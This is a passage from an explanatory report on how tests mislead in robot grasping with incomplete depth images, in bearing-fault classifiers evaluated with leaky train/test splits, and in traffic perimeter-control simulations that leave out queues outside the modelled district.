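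A few research teams deliberately vary some test conditions instead of keeping them fixed. The grasping trials in *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) use reflective, translucent and matt tabletops, and its method for estimating depth from colour images beat the alternatives on all of them. *FuseGrasp* (2025), which adds radar to a camera, measures the error on transparent objects at different hours of the day and compares plastic with glass. *SR3D* (2025) varies the object's pose and the camera angle over ten attempts on each of seven objects. It also tests a rival method with the same grasp-planning program, so that differences in planning don't explain differences in the results. Each study covers only a few values of the conditions it varies.

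### Holes that appear only in use

Rasool and colleagues tested how a robot that learned from complete depth images performs when its images have holes, meaning pixels with no depth reading. They used simulation because nobody can add or remove holes in a real camera's output without changing something else. The robot arm learned to pick up a cube by imitating recorded demonstrations. They tried three image-processing networks, and for each condition they trained eight copies and gave each 200 attempts. In the conditions with holes, about 16% of the wrist camera's pixels had no reading, the rate they had measured on the real camera at that working distance.

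The first column of figures shows the success rate with colour images alone. The other columns show the change, in percentage points, when the robot also received depth.

| Network | Colour only | Complete depth throughout | Holes in training and use | Holes only in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.9% | +9.9 | −1.3 | −4.1 |
| DINOv2 | 76.2% | +9.9 | +1.8 | −14.2 |
| MoGe-2 | 69.0% | +10.0 | +0.3 | −27.1 |

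Complete depth images improved success by about ten points. When the images had holes from the start, the improvement disappeared, apparently because the robot learned to ignore depth. To check this, Rasool and colleagues gave it depth images from a different scene, and its success barely changed. Robots trained on complete depth continued to rely on it when holes appeared, and with two of the three networks they did much worse than the colour-only version. The drop for ResNet-18 was small enough to be chance. Even holes in 0.5% of the image reduced these robots' success by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

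A laboratory that tested only with complete depth data, and so left out holes in the data, would therefore choose the depth-based robot, but a site with this camera might do better with the colour-only one.

Random noise did much less harm. At 20 times the real camera's noise level, depth still added between 5.6 and 11 points. But the simulation gave each pixel its own independent error, whereas a reflected lamp can shift the depth readings across a whole patch of film in the same direction, so this doesn't show that false matches are harmless. The simulated holes were also small squares scattered at random, while real holes tend to be larger and to stay on the same surface. A further test with a more realistic pattern made no clear difference, but at that rate of missing depth the robots were already ignoring depth.

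The robot normally receives a map marking which pixels have no reading. In the simulation, when the researchers filled each hole with the nearest valid distance and marked it as valid, most of the benefit returned, with gains of 7.1 to 10.6 points. They caution that on a real robot this could put a false surface on the object it has to grasp. That seems especially risky with a clear bag, where the nearest valid reading may come from the belt.

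### Grippers that need less accurate distances

Engineers can also make the pick depend less on the sensor reading. *Compliant Suction Gripper with Seamless Deployment and Retraction for Robust Picking* (Yoo, Eom and colleagues, 2022) describes a gripper built from a long spring inside an airtight plastic sleeve, with a suction cup at the end. Before a pick, a vacuum pump empties the sleeve, which keeps the spring short. A valve then connects the sleeve to the open cup, and air enters through the cup. The spring extends, pushing the cup towards the object and bending if the surface is tilted. The gripper needs no sensor to detect when to stop extending, because no more air can enter once the cup seals against the object. The pump then empties the sleeve again, and the spring shortens and lifts the object.

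Yoo and colleagues' gripper picked up objects over a range of 79 mm and at tilts of up to 60°, about six times the distance and twice the angle of a conventional bellows-shaped cup of similar length. These limits are separate, because the gripper failed at smaller tilts as the distance grew when the team tried to pick up a light plate ten times at each combination of distance and tilt. They also demonstrated the gripper taking clear dishes out of a bin, but gave no success rate.

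A planner that doesn't know whether its depth reading is too near or too far would have to aim for the middle of this range, leaving about 4 cm on either side. In the stereo example, that covers a one-pixel mismatch at 1 m (3.4 cm) but not a three-pixel one. It would also cover the average error of about 2.4 cm that *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* reports for clear objects in a tote. No gripper of this size could make up for the lamp reflection that reads as 3 m, and a springy cup doesn't help if a hole in the depth image keeps the software from detecting the parcel.

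*TetraGrip* (2025) describes a gripper with several suction cups, each with a small distance sensor, that adjust as they approach the object. Measuring from close up should avoid some of the overhead camera's errors, but the sensors still use time of flight, so clear or mirror-like film might cause false readings too.

All of these grippers need a surface that the cup can seal against. In *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026), a suction gripper attempted three plastic bags in five positions each, with nothing else in the scene. It averaged zero on these and also scored zero on mesh bags, because air leaked in around the cup or through the material. More accurate depth would not have changed that. A taut mailing bag around a flat product probably seals better than a loose bag from food waste, so the result may not carry over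 to parcels. The researchers then left both kinds of bag out of their suction tests in cluttered scenes.

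## Re-testing vibration models on bearings they have not seen

A ball bearing consists of two steel rings with a row of balls between them and a cage that keeps the balls evenly spaced. In most machines, the inner ring turns with the shaft while the outer ring stays still in its housing. The balls roll along a track, called a race, in each ring. If a pit forms in the outer race, every ball hits it as it rolls past.

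Each ball has a moving race on one side and a stationary one on the other, so its centre travels at half the speed of the moving race. The cage therefore turns at slightly less than half the speed of the shaft, and each of the $n$ balls passes the pit once per turn of the cage. The number of knocks per second is

$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\,f\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

where $f$ is the shaft's speed in turns per second, $d$ is the diameter of a ball, $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\varphi$ is the angle at which the balls press on the races. With 9 balls, a shaft speed of 30 Hz, $d/D$ = 0.2 and $\varphi$ = 0, the rate is 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 Hz. For a pit in the inner race, the minus sign becomes a plus and the rate rises to 162 Hz, so the rate helps to identify the damaged part.

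The knocks can be hard to find in the raw signal. *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) describes how background noise masks them in a widely used set of recordings, especially when the damage is to a ball or the inner race. An ordinary frequency spectrum may not help much, because each knock makes the housing ring, often at several thousand hertz, and most of the energy appears there instead of at 108 Hz.

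Engineers get around this with an *envelope spectrum*. Software keeps only the high frequencies, where the ringing is, traces the outline of the signal as it swells and fades, and calculates the spectrum of that outline. The outline swells 108 times a second, so the envelope spectrum has a peak at 108 Hz and usually others at multiples such as 216 and 324 Hz.

In one machine-learning approach, software calculates features such as the strength of the vibration and the height of the envelope peaks at the fault frequencies, and a classifier learns which combinations indicate a fault. In the other, a neural network derives its own features from the raw signal or its spectrum. Both learn from labelled recordings, mostly from test rigs, and neither has to rely on the knocks. If one damaged bearing has a distinctive hum unrelated to its damage, the model can learn to associate the hum with the fault.

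### How test data leak into training

A recording from a rig usually lasts several seconds. Researchers cut it into shorter windows, then train the model on some and test it on others. The test is too easy if the two sets share information that the model wouldn't have in service, a flaw called *data leakage*.

In leakage by segment, windows from one recording end up in both the training and test sets. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) describes a setup in which each window overlaps the next by half and 20% of the windows go into the test set. If the selection is random within each fault type, about 96% of the test windows share at least half their data points with a training window (1 − 0.2² = 0.96).

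Splitting by operating condition looks stricter, but it can leave the same physical bearings in both the training and test sets. For example, researchers might train on recordings of a set of bearings at three motor loads and test on recordings of the same bearings at a fourth. No recording appears in both sets, but a model that has learned to recognise a bearing can still give the right answer without detecting the fault.

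Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, use the term "bearing-level leakage" for any overlap in physical bearings between the training and test sets. They recommend a *bearing-wise split*, which puts each bearing in only one of the two sets. This matches conditions in a plant, where mechanics replace worn bearings and the model then has to assess new ones. In a test with leakage, the model is assessed on bearings it was trained on, so adding more windows from the same bearings doesn't show how well it would perform on new ones.

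Recognising a bearing can make a test harder. If the training set contains a bearing only while it is healthy and the test set contains it only after it develops a fault, recognising it pushes the model towards wrongly classifying it as healthy. Vieira and colleagues don't count this kind of overlap as leakage.

### A score above the theoretical maximum

Vieira and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with simulated data, for which they could calculate the best possible score. The data covered 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Three measurements indicated faults, each averaging 0 for healthy bearings and 1.5 for faulty ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 measurements, one per bearing, identified the individual bearings and had nothing to do with faults.

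The most accurate way to classify an unfamiliar bearing is to average the three useful measurements and call the bearing faulty if the result exceeds 0.75. The average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean, and the method is right 90.30% of the time.

Two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a small decision tree, scored above this ceiling when the test samples came from the training bearings. Logistic regression, the more flexible of the two, seemed better in this leaky test, but the decision tree did better on new bearings once the training set included at least four bearings. The leaky test therefore inflated the scores and made the wrong model look better. Adding training bearings reduced the leakage effect and improved the scores on new bearings.

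To find out how common leaky tests are, Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested models within one dataset. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not explain its method. All 17 papers that explained their method reported results above 97%. The sample can't give a precise rate for the field because it is small and only ten of the papers were randomly selected from a journal search.

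Vieira and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found the problem in 40 of 41 studies using data from Case Western Reserve University. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, published in 2024, is more cautious about 55 studies that used data from Paderborn University. It identifies ten as likely to be affected and only six as having dealt with leakage properly, which leaves 39 in neither group.

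### Changing only the test bearings

Several earlier studies had found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% under stricter splits. However, moving bearings into the test set also left fewer for training, which could have caused part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model once and testing it on different sets of recordings.

The re-tests used three public datasets. The Ottawa data cover 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged. The 17 bearings taken from the Paderborn data were either healthy or had developed damage in accelerated wear tests. The Case Western experimenters made the faults in their bearings with electrical sparks.

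The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the fault types, of a neural network that received frequency spectra as input. Vieira and colleagues express AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in a new state or condition | Unused parts of training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
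| Case Western | 64.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Training is the same within each row, so a shortage of training bearings cannot explain the differences. The small gain for Ottawa in the middle column may understate the effect, because only the recordings of severe faults in that test came from training bearings, and these made up at most a third of the test set. The Paderborn data also include repeated recordings of the same bearing under identical conditions. When Vieira and colleagues trained the model on some of these repeats and tested it on others, it again scored 100%.

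In the Case Western experiment, each model trained on three recordings, one for each type of fault, and scored almost perfectly on the same bearings at other loads. But the unseen bearings had faults of a different size, so the fall to 64.3% combines the effects of a new bearing and a new fault size. The experiment also had no recordings of healthy bearings, so it measured how well the models told faults apart, not whether they could detect one.

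Leakage can also hide the benefit of a design choice. On unseen Paderborn bearings, the network scored 77.0% with envelope spectra and 54.3% with raw signals. On unused parts of the training recordings, it scored 100.0% and 98.6%. An engineer who saw only the second pair of scores would have little reason to prefer envelope spectra.

### The best scores on unseen bearings

Vieira and colleagues fixed these models' settings to isolate leakage. In separate experiments, they tuned several models and tested each on 100 bearing-wise splits. The best average AUROC was 93.12% on the Ottawa data, 79.56% on Paderborn and 85.06% on Case Western. These scores should not be compared with those in the table, because the training and test sets were different. Some of the test bearings also appeared in the tuning splits, which may have raised the scores slightly.

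A neural network did best on the Ottawa and Paderborn data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, beat the network's best score on the Case Western data by more than ten points. It also did better on a fourth dataset, from Hanoi, scoring 80.50% to the network's 76.86%.

A maintenance team needs to know how many false alarms it will get. Vieira and colleagues report this for the best model on each of the three main datasets, with the alarm threshold set to detect 90% of the faults of each type:

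| Fault | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner race | 6.5% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Outer race | 7.6% | 60.2% | 41.7% |
| Ball | 9.1% | not tested | 34.8% |
| Cage | 46.3% | not tested | not tested |

Suppose a plant checks 1,000 bearings once, and ten have outer-race faults. At the Ottawa rate, the model would correctly flag nine and raise about 75 false alarms. At the Paderborn rate, it would raise nearly 600 false alarms. Some false alarms in the table are for damaged bearings, because an outer-race alarm also counts as false if the bearing has only an inner-race fault. Such an alarm might still lead a mechanic to the damaged bearing.

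Vieira and colleagues could find the threshold that detected 90% of faults because they knew the condition of every test bearing. A plant has to set its threshold before it knows which new bearings will fail, so it could detect more or less than 90% of faults.

### How much a thousand windows are worth

Windows from the same bearing resemble one another, and a model that gets one wrong will probably get others wrong too. A test with thousands of windows can therefore contain much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a tester has $n$ windows, with $m$ from each bearing, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's results on two windows from the same bearing. The *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent windows that would give an equally precise average, is

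$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 windows come from 10 bearings and the correlation between windows from the same bearing is 0.9, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 11. Recording the same bearings for ten times as long would still give about 11. Taking 10 windows from each of 100 bearings would raise it to about 110 without adding any windows.

This greatly affects the upper bound on the error rate after a test without errors. A thousand independent successes would give a bound of about 0.3%, whereas 11 give about 24%.

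Vieira and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. The Ottawa test sets had up to 240 windows, but these came from 24 recordings of eight bearings. Many windows from the same recording received almost identical scores, so the graph of detections against false alarms rose in steps instead of smoothly. Repeating the test on 100 splits shows how much the score depends on which bearings are in the training set. But it doesn't add any bearings, so it gives only limited information about how the model would perform on 20 new ones.

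Training on more bearings also helps. When Vieira and colleagues varied the number of Ottawa training bearings but kept the total number of training samples about the same, the average score rose with the number of bearings. The pattern was the same for the Paderborn scores.

### Conflicting results from Paderborn

Some researchers have reported much better results on unseen Paderborn bearings. The team that released the dataset in 2016 used a bearing-wise split and reported 98.3% accuracy in separating healthy bearings, inner-race faults and outer-race faults. At least two later studies also seem to have used strict bearing-wise splits and achieved good results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce the results, although they say these papers explain their splits clearly.

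The reason for the gap isn't known. Vieira and colleagues used two more bearings than the original team and measured AUROC instead of accuracy, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the earlier results are right, the earlier methods found signs of damage that the newer models missed, and the low Paderborn scores reflect the limits of those models more than the difficulty of the task. The evidence of leakage would still stand, because it comes from testing the same trained model on familiar and unfamiliar bearings.

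A more recent attempt also fell short of the original result. *Learning the Language of Vibration*, a 2026 conference paper by Mannone, Fischer and Dazer, describes VibFM, a *foundation model*, which learns from a large and varied collection of data before researchers adapt it to particular tasks. VibFM trained on about 400 hours of vibration from 16 public datasets, not including Paderborn. Software turned each recording into an image of how its frequencies changed over time and hid 70% of the image. VibFM learned to fill in the hidden parts, a task that required no fault labels.

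Mannone and colleagues then tested VibFM on 15 Paderborn bearings, using nine for training and six for testing in each of ten splits. A model with the same design but without VibFM's broad earlier training was right 48.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Keeping VibFM fixed and training only a small classifier on its output raised accuracy to 75.12%, and adjusting the whole model raised it to 85.52%. That is still almost 13 points below the 98.3% that the original team reported for the same type of split with simpler methods.

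All three versions learned from labelled Paderborn recordings, so their training data included the test rig, though not the test bearings. Mannone and colleagues warn that a model can learn a rig's characteristic response to vibration instead of the signs of a fault. They cite a 2021 experiment in which removing the timing information from such images had little effect on accuracy. Because a bearing defect produces knocks at regular intervals, this suggests that some of the networks relied on the rig's overall frequency profile. Training on 16 datasets should reduce this risk but, according to Mannone and colleagues, does not eliminate it.

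### Adding workshop noise

Adding noise to laboratory recordings can bring a test closer to service conditions. Iunusova and Archenti (2025), in *Lab-to-Field Generalization Gap*, did this at KTH in Stockholm. Their model used bearing vibration to detect an unbalanced rotor rather than a damaged bearing. The recordings came from a public dataset made on one rig, with small weights producing four levels of unbalance. The experimenters had taken the unbalance assembly apart and rebuilt it between the training and test recordings, so the test included some natural variation.

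Iunusova and Archenti added random hiss, 50 Hz electrical hum, sudden spikes or all three to the test recordings. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that used *transfer learning*, which here meant converting the clean and noisy recordings into more similar features. Transfer learning improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in some of the noisiest tests.

The ordinary classifier detected over 90% of cases at the three higher levels of unbalance but often raised false alarms on balanced rotors. The transfer-learning model raised few false alarms but had trouble detecting mild unbalance. With limited data, it detected only about 10% of cases at the second-highest level. If missing a fault costs more than an unnecessary inspection, a plant might prefer the ordinary classifier despite its lower accuracy.

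All the workshop noise was synthetic. Iunusova and Archenti chose its strength partly to keep accuracy between about 50% and 95% when they combined the three types. This made differences between the methods easier to see, but it means the results can't show how much accuracy a model would lose in a real workshop. The method also needs recordings from the new site to match with the laboratory data. In the experiment, half of those recordings came from unbalanced rotors, but a workshop that had just installed its sensors would probably have very few recordings of that kind.

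### What one rig cannot test

A bearing-wise split tests the model on bearings it hasn't seen, but if they share a rig with the training bearings, the housing, sensor position and surrounding machinery are usually the same. The housing affects the recordings because it strengthens some frequencies and weakens others as vibration travels through it to the sensor. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model would work on a pump with a heavier casing or a noisy gearbox next to it. Load and speed may be fixed too, as they were in all the Ottawa recordings that Vieira and colleagues used.

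The way a dataset was built can also make a model's score misleading. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) notes that the type of fault in the Ottawa data is correlated with the bearing's manufacturer, so a model could score well by recognising the manufacturer. In the Hanoi data, each new bearing also has different dimensions, so a low score could come from the new bearing or from its size. The paper also describes near-perfect scores on another Ottawa dataset, with varying speeds, but says that they do not show that the model would work on an independent machine.

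How the damage arose also matters. Vieira and colleagues report that the team that produced the Paderborn data found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on naturally worn bearings. Every fault in the Case Western data is artificial, so even splitting those recordings by bearing does not test a model on natural wear.

Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik try to test such changes separately in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2026). Their benchmark has six fixed scenarios, which cover changes in load, measurement setup, fault, operating condition, source of damage and bearing. They assign whole recordings to training or testing before cutting any windows, which prevents leakage by segment, but the same bearing can still appear in both sets in the load scenario. The bearing scenario holds out specific bearings, but only four, one for each class,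 so a model that misjudges one bearing could get a whole class wrong.

Knap and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly in some scenarios but much worse in others. The neural networks' results could also depend on their random starting values, as D'Amour and colleagues found with the image classifiers they studied, so Knap and colleagues repeated the final tests with three sets of starting values.

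Vieira and colleagues recommend keeping whole machines out of the training data when a model has to work on unfamiliar machines. Where a plant has many sensors but no record of which bearing was installed when, they suggest holding out groups of neighbouring sensors, because one sensor can pick up vibration from the next bearing along. Both methods vary more of the conditions that a single rig keeps fixed, but they need recordings of known faults from several machines or places, which few plants have.

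Testing on held-out machines still doesn't cover conditions missing from the labels, such as the consequences of a machine's failure or a type of fault that nobody included. Vieira and colleagues caution that if other faults are possible, "no fault" means only that the model detected none of the labeled faults. A model trained only on damage to races, balls and cages could return "no fault" for a pump that was running short of oil.

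## Traffic simulations and the queues outside the modelled area

Perimeter control holds cars at the edge of a district, so a signal platform can improve its score by making them wait where the simulation doesn't count them. Determining whether drivers benefit overall requires data from both sides of the boundary.

### Why a district can have too many cars

As more cars enter a nearly empty district, more of them reach their destinations each hour, until queues inside the district start to block junctions and the rate falls. Traffic engineers plot this relation as a *network fundamental diagram*, a curve of traffic flow against the number of vehicles in the area.

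*Multi-gated perimeter flow control for monocentric cities* (Mat Jusoh and Ampountolas, 2024) uses a curve fitted to simulations of 2.5 square miles of downtown San Francisco. According to the curve, about 25,000 vehicles an hour finish their trips or leave the district when 2,000 vehicles are in it. The rate rises to about 40,000 an hour with 5,000 vehicles and falls to about 16,000 with 12,000.

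Perimeter control tries to keep the number of vehicles near the top of this curve. Let $n$ be the number in the district and $O(n)$ the rate at which they finish or leave. On approach road $i$, $d_i$ vehicles arrive each hour, the signal admits $q_i$ and $\ell_i$ are waiting. If $a$ is the traffic that no boundary signal controls, such as cars leaving car parks inside, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \sum_i q_i + a - O(n), \qquad \frac{d\ell_i}{dt} = d_i - q_i$$

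A common controller adjusts the total inflow $q$ once in every signal cycle $k$:

$$q(k) = q(k-1) - K_P\,[n(k)-n(k-1)] + K_I\,[\hat n - n(k)]$$

The term with $K_P$ cuts the inflow while the district is filling up. The term with $K_I$ cuts it when the district is above its target $\hat n$ and raises it when the district is below. *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (Riehl, Künstler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in which each vehicle above the target reduces the share of green time by 0.7 percentage points. A zone ten vehicles over its target loses about six seconds of green from a 90-second cycle.

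If an optimiser minimises only the vehicle-hours inside the district, $\int n\,dt$, holding a car at the boundary improves the score for as long as the car waits, and the best plan is to admit no cars. Designers prevent this extreme by setting a minimum green time, which is 20% of the cycle in Riehl and colleagues' simulation. Above that minimum, the optimiser can still improve the score by moving delay outside the district. Minimising $\int (n + \sum_i \ell_i)\,dt$, which includes the queues outside, removes this advantage because a waiting car counts the same on either side of the boundary.

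### The cost of one queue

An approach road receives 1,200 vehicles an hour, and the signal at the boundary admits 900. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting. At 7 m each, they fill about 1 km of a single lane. Arrivals then fall to 600 an hour while the signal still admits 900, so the queue clears in another half hour. The queue averages 75 vehicles over the hour, so the total wait is 75 vehicle-hours.

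A simulation that counts only the roads inside the modelled area might show a traffic scheme saving 40 vehicle-hours, while one that also counts the queue outside it would show a net loss of 35 vehicle-hours.

The total waiting time also grows faster than the length of the busy period. If the heavy arrivals lasted an hour instead of half an hour, 300 vehicles would be waiting at the end, and the total wait would be 300 vehicle-hours. A test with a short rush hour can therefore greatly underestimate the delay caused by a long one, even if it counts the queue correctly.

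### Queues that take up road space

The simplest models use a *point queue*, which treats waiting cars as if stacked on top of one another at the stop line. A point queue gives the right total of 75 vehicle-hours, but its 150 cars take up no road space. Mat Jusoh and Ampountolas note that if approach roads can hold unlimited queues and demand doesn't depend on the signals, minimising everyone's total time is equivalent to maximising the rate at which vehicles leave the district. The total then doesn't depend on which road the cars wait on.

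On a real street it does matter. Osorio and Bierlaire, in *Network Performance Optimization Using a Queueing Network Model*, give each lane a maximum number of cars:

$$k_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{L+g}{v+g} \right\rfloor$$

Here $L$ is the length of the lane, $v$ the average length of a car and $g$ the smallest gap between cars, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 4 m cars and 1 m gaps, a 300 m lane holds 60. Once it is full, the next car has to stop in the road behind. If that blocks the junction upstream, it causes *spillback*, which also delays drivers who are crossing the junction without entering the district. Osorio and Bierlaire consider point queues reasonable only when congestion is moderate, because point queues do not represent spillback or gridlock.

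Mat Jusoh and Ampountolas list 15 San Francisco approaches, each with space for between 44 and 269 vehicles. Only four could hold the 150 cars in the example above.

Holding cars back can block a turning as well as a junction. *Operation of traffic signal systems in oversaturated conditions*, a US study, simulated a congested road in Virginia and cut the green time for northbound traffic by 20% at one junction. This slowed the growth of a queue for a left turn further on. But the cars held back could block drivers turning right onto a toll road, including those who didn't need the left turn.

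In *Optimal Traffic Signal Control of Isolated Oversaturated Intersections Using Predicted Demand*, Mohajerpoor, Cai and Ramezani describe overloaded junctions at the boundary as a by-product of perimeter control. They warn that simple queueing models give inaccurate queue lengths and delays at such junctions. Their signal-timing method minimises a combination of delay and the probability of spillback while the queue is growing.

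### Cars that cannot enter the simulation

Giving queues a physical length creates another problem at the edge of the map. When the first stretch of road is full, the simulator keeps the next car in a *virtual queue* outside the network until there is space. Only some of the simulator's outputs include this wait.

SUMO, a free simulator that many researchers use, records the time a car waits to enter the road network as "departure delay". In Eclipse's *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* (2022), a mailing-list exchange, a developer explains that SUMO's "time loss" covers only delay after a car has entered, and that it is often useful to add the two. The trip records also leave out cars that haven't arrived by the end of the run, unless the user changes a setting. SUMO's *Instantiating within the Simulation* lists a separate average for cars that could not enter for lack of road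 space. Users can also colour each street by its backlog of waiting cars to find the problem, according to SUMO's documentation.

Vissim, a commercial simulator, also counts cars waiting to enter the network separately. PTV Group's *Vehicle network performance* lists "latent" demand separately and defines the average number of stops using only vehicles that are in the network or have arrived, which excludes cars in the virtual queue. According to PTV Group's *Showing delay measurements in lists*, Vissim measures delay by comparing actual with ideal travel time as a vehicle leaves a measured section, so the measurements can't include a car that hasn't reached that section.

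Both programs therefore provide the missing figures, but the main delay figure may not include them. Suppose the modelled part of the approach in the example is 300 m long. At 7 m per car, it holds about 43 cars, and at the peak the other 107 are in the virtual queue. Time spent in the virtual queue accounts for about 38 of the 75 vehicle-hours. Even with part of the approach modelled, a researcher who used only SUMO's time loss would count the other 37, subtract them from the 40 saved inside and report a gain of 3 vehicle-hours instead of a loss of 35.

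The Texas transport department's guidance, *Unmet Demand*, recommends extending the network far enough to hold the longest queues and running the simulation until congestion clears. If some cars still can't enter, analysts typically report those cars' delay separately.

The traffic counts used in a simulation can also leave out queued cars. A detector on a congested road counts only the vehicles that get past it, which may be fewer than the number trying to. The US study corrected its Virginia counts for this, which raised the peak volume significantly.

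### Similar results inside, different queues outside

Mat Jusoh and Ampountolas tested a multi-gated controller that takes the queues into account. It predicts the queue on each of the 15 approaches and the number of vehicles in the district, and chooses a separate inflow for each approach. They compared it with two simpler rules that take one total inflow for the district and divide it among the approaches, either by how many vehicles each road can hold or by its normal flow.

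The multi-gated controller and the two rules protected the district about equally well, but differed in how much time vehicles spent at the gates. In one test, every approach began with a queue that filled 70% of its space, and no more vehicles arrived. When the district started with 3,000 vehicles, the average time at the gates was 23 vehicle-hours with the multi-gated controller, 203 with either rule and 317 with no control. When it started close to gridlock, with 12,000 vehicles, the figures were 53, 378 and 520.

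The study also tested a controller with no queues in its model, which brought the district to its target in about 45 minutes, while the multi-gated controller took about an hour. A developer who looked only at the district would have preferred the faster controller.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The tests used essentially the same equations as the controller, with some random disturbance, so they couldn't reveal an error in those equations. The queues had a maximum length but couldn't block a side road.

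### Learned signals around a grid

In *Perimeter Control with Heterogeneous Metering Rates for Cordon Signals*, Yu, Laharotte and colleagues (2023) simulated individual cars in SUMO. The district was a grid of 25 junctions with 20 approach roads, each 1 km long. Cars entered for 80 minutes, and the simulation continued until all had arrived, so no queue was left uncounted at the end.

Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Every five seconds, the software at each boundary signal chooses which traffic gets a green light. In training, its reward rose when cars at its own junction spent less time stopped, and fell if an approach became too full or the lights changed too often. Yu and colleagues then added a rule for use after training. When the district is above its target, the rule lowers the value of any choice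 that lets cars in or keeps them from leaving.

The table gives the total time vehicles spent on the roads, in vehicle-hours, when demand was heavier on some sides of the district than on others.

| Control of the boundary signals | Inside the district | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 2,836 | 10,385 |
| Gating, same inflow at every gate | 1,928 | 9,093 |
| Gating, more inflow where queues are longer | 2,208 | 12,715 |
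| Learned control with the added rule | 1,604 | 6,665 |

Compared with fixed signal timings, letting more cars in from the longest queues cut the time vehicles spent inside the district by 22% but increased the time they spent in the whole network by 22%. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to the streets just inside the busiest gates, which filled up and spilled back while streets near quieter gates still had room. The controller regulated the total number of vehicles in the district but did not account for how evenly they were spread. Because they were spread unevenly, the district carried less traffic than the total would suggest.

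The choice of limit shows even more clearly how delay can move outside the district. Yu and colleagues tried a simple controller that closed every gate when traffic in the district exceeded a limit, set first at the equivalent of about 850 vehicles and then at 1,000. Compared with the higher limit, the lower one saved 22 vehicle-hours inside the district but added about 850 vehicle-hours across the whole network. An engineer who tuned the limit using only the district's figure would have chosen the lower one.

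In another comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the software on demand that varied from gate to gate, then tested it on that pattern and on the one in the table. On the training pattern, cars spent less time in the whole network under the learned signals without the added rule than under fixed timings or any form of gating. On the other pattern, those signals caused gridlock, and some cars never arrived. If the team had tested only the training pattern, the version without the rule would have seemed safe to use.

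The final tests used only one random set of arrivals for each pattern, so the exact percentages could change with another set. The 20 approach roads outside the modelled area also never met, so a long queue on one could not block another junction. This probably makes the schemes with long queues look better than they would in a city.

### When gating shortens the queues outside

Gating adds the full 75 vehicle-hours of waiting in the earlier example only if the approach would otherwise have had no queue. Traffic from a congested district can back up onto its approaches even without gating. If congestion inside the district limited this approach to 800 vehicles an hour, 200 vehicles would be waiting after half an hour, the queue would take another hour to clear, and the total wait would be 150 vehicle-hours. Gating that kept the district moving and admitted 900 vehicles an hour would halve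 that wait and also save time inside the district.

Yu and colleagues' simulation partly answers the objection that gating only moves queues. Compared with fixed timings, gating made the queues at the gates longer at first but shorter in the second half of the simulation, because by then the district was congested under fixed timings. Over the whole run, gating with the same inflow at every gate increased the time spent in those queues by 6% but reduced the total time in the network by 12%.

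Riehl and colleagues tested gating on a more realistic network, San Francisco's Financial District, with three zones, 46 signal-controlled junctions and more than 125,000 trips over 24 hours. Gating raised the average flow from 581 to 662 vehicles an hour and the average speed from 25.8 to 30.1 km/h. They also report that queues at the perimeter were much shorter at busy times, and illustrate this with graphs from one run.

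The averages over ten runs are less favourable. With ordinary gating, the mean queue at perimeter junctions grew from 4.37 to 4.62 vehicles, or 5.7%, and the longest queues grew by 2.6%. Most of the increase came from one zone, where the mean rose from 3.28 to 3.89, while another zone improved slightly. Flow inside the zones increased by 14%, but the average time lost per trip rose by about 0.5%, which is less than the variation between runs, so the average driver saved no measurable time. If time lost is SUMO's standard measure, it excludes any wait to enter the simulation.

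Queues fell below their level without control only after Riehl and colleagues changed how the junctions shared green time. One version gave each junction green time in proportion to its queue. The other met small requests in full and divided the remaining time equally among the junctions with longer queues. The proportional version reduced the mean queue to about 4.24 vehicles, 3% lower than without control, and cut the average time lost per trip by about 2%. Drivers on both sides of the boundary could share these small gains.

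Yu and colleagues found that favouring the longest queues made matters much worse. Their network differed from Riehl and colleagues', as did the details of their method. Yu and colleagues blame the combination of closely spaced gates and very heavy demand in their grid, where the streets behind the busiest gates had no room for the extra cars. Riehl and colleagues' version also kept every junction's green share between 20% and 50%, which may have prevented any one gate from overfilling the streets behind it.

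Gating can shorten the queues outside a district if the district would otherwise become congested enough for traffic to back up beyond it, and if the streets just inside each gate can take the cars it admits. Simulations that include the approach roads can test both conditions. To test a third requirement, that the queues don't block other traffic, they also need to include the junctions further out.

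### Drivers who keep to their plans

A driver who meets a long queue every morning may try another road, leave earlier or take a bus. In many simulations, the driver joins the queue regardless. In the US study, simulated vehicles did not change route or destination, or give up the trip, in response to congestion. Osorio and Bierlaire also keep drivers' route choices fixed while they adjust the signals.

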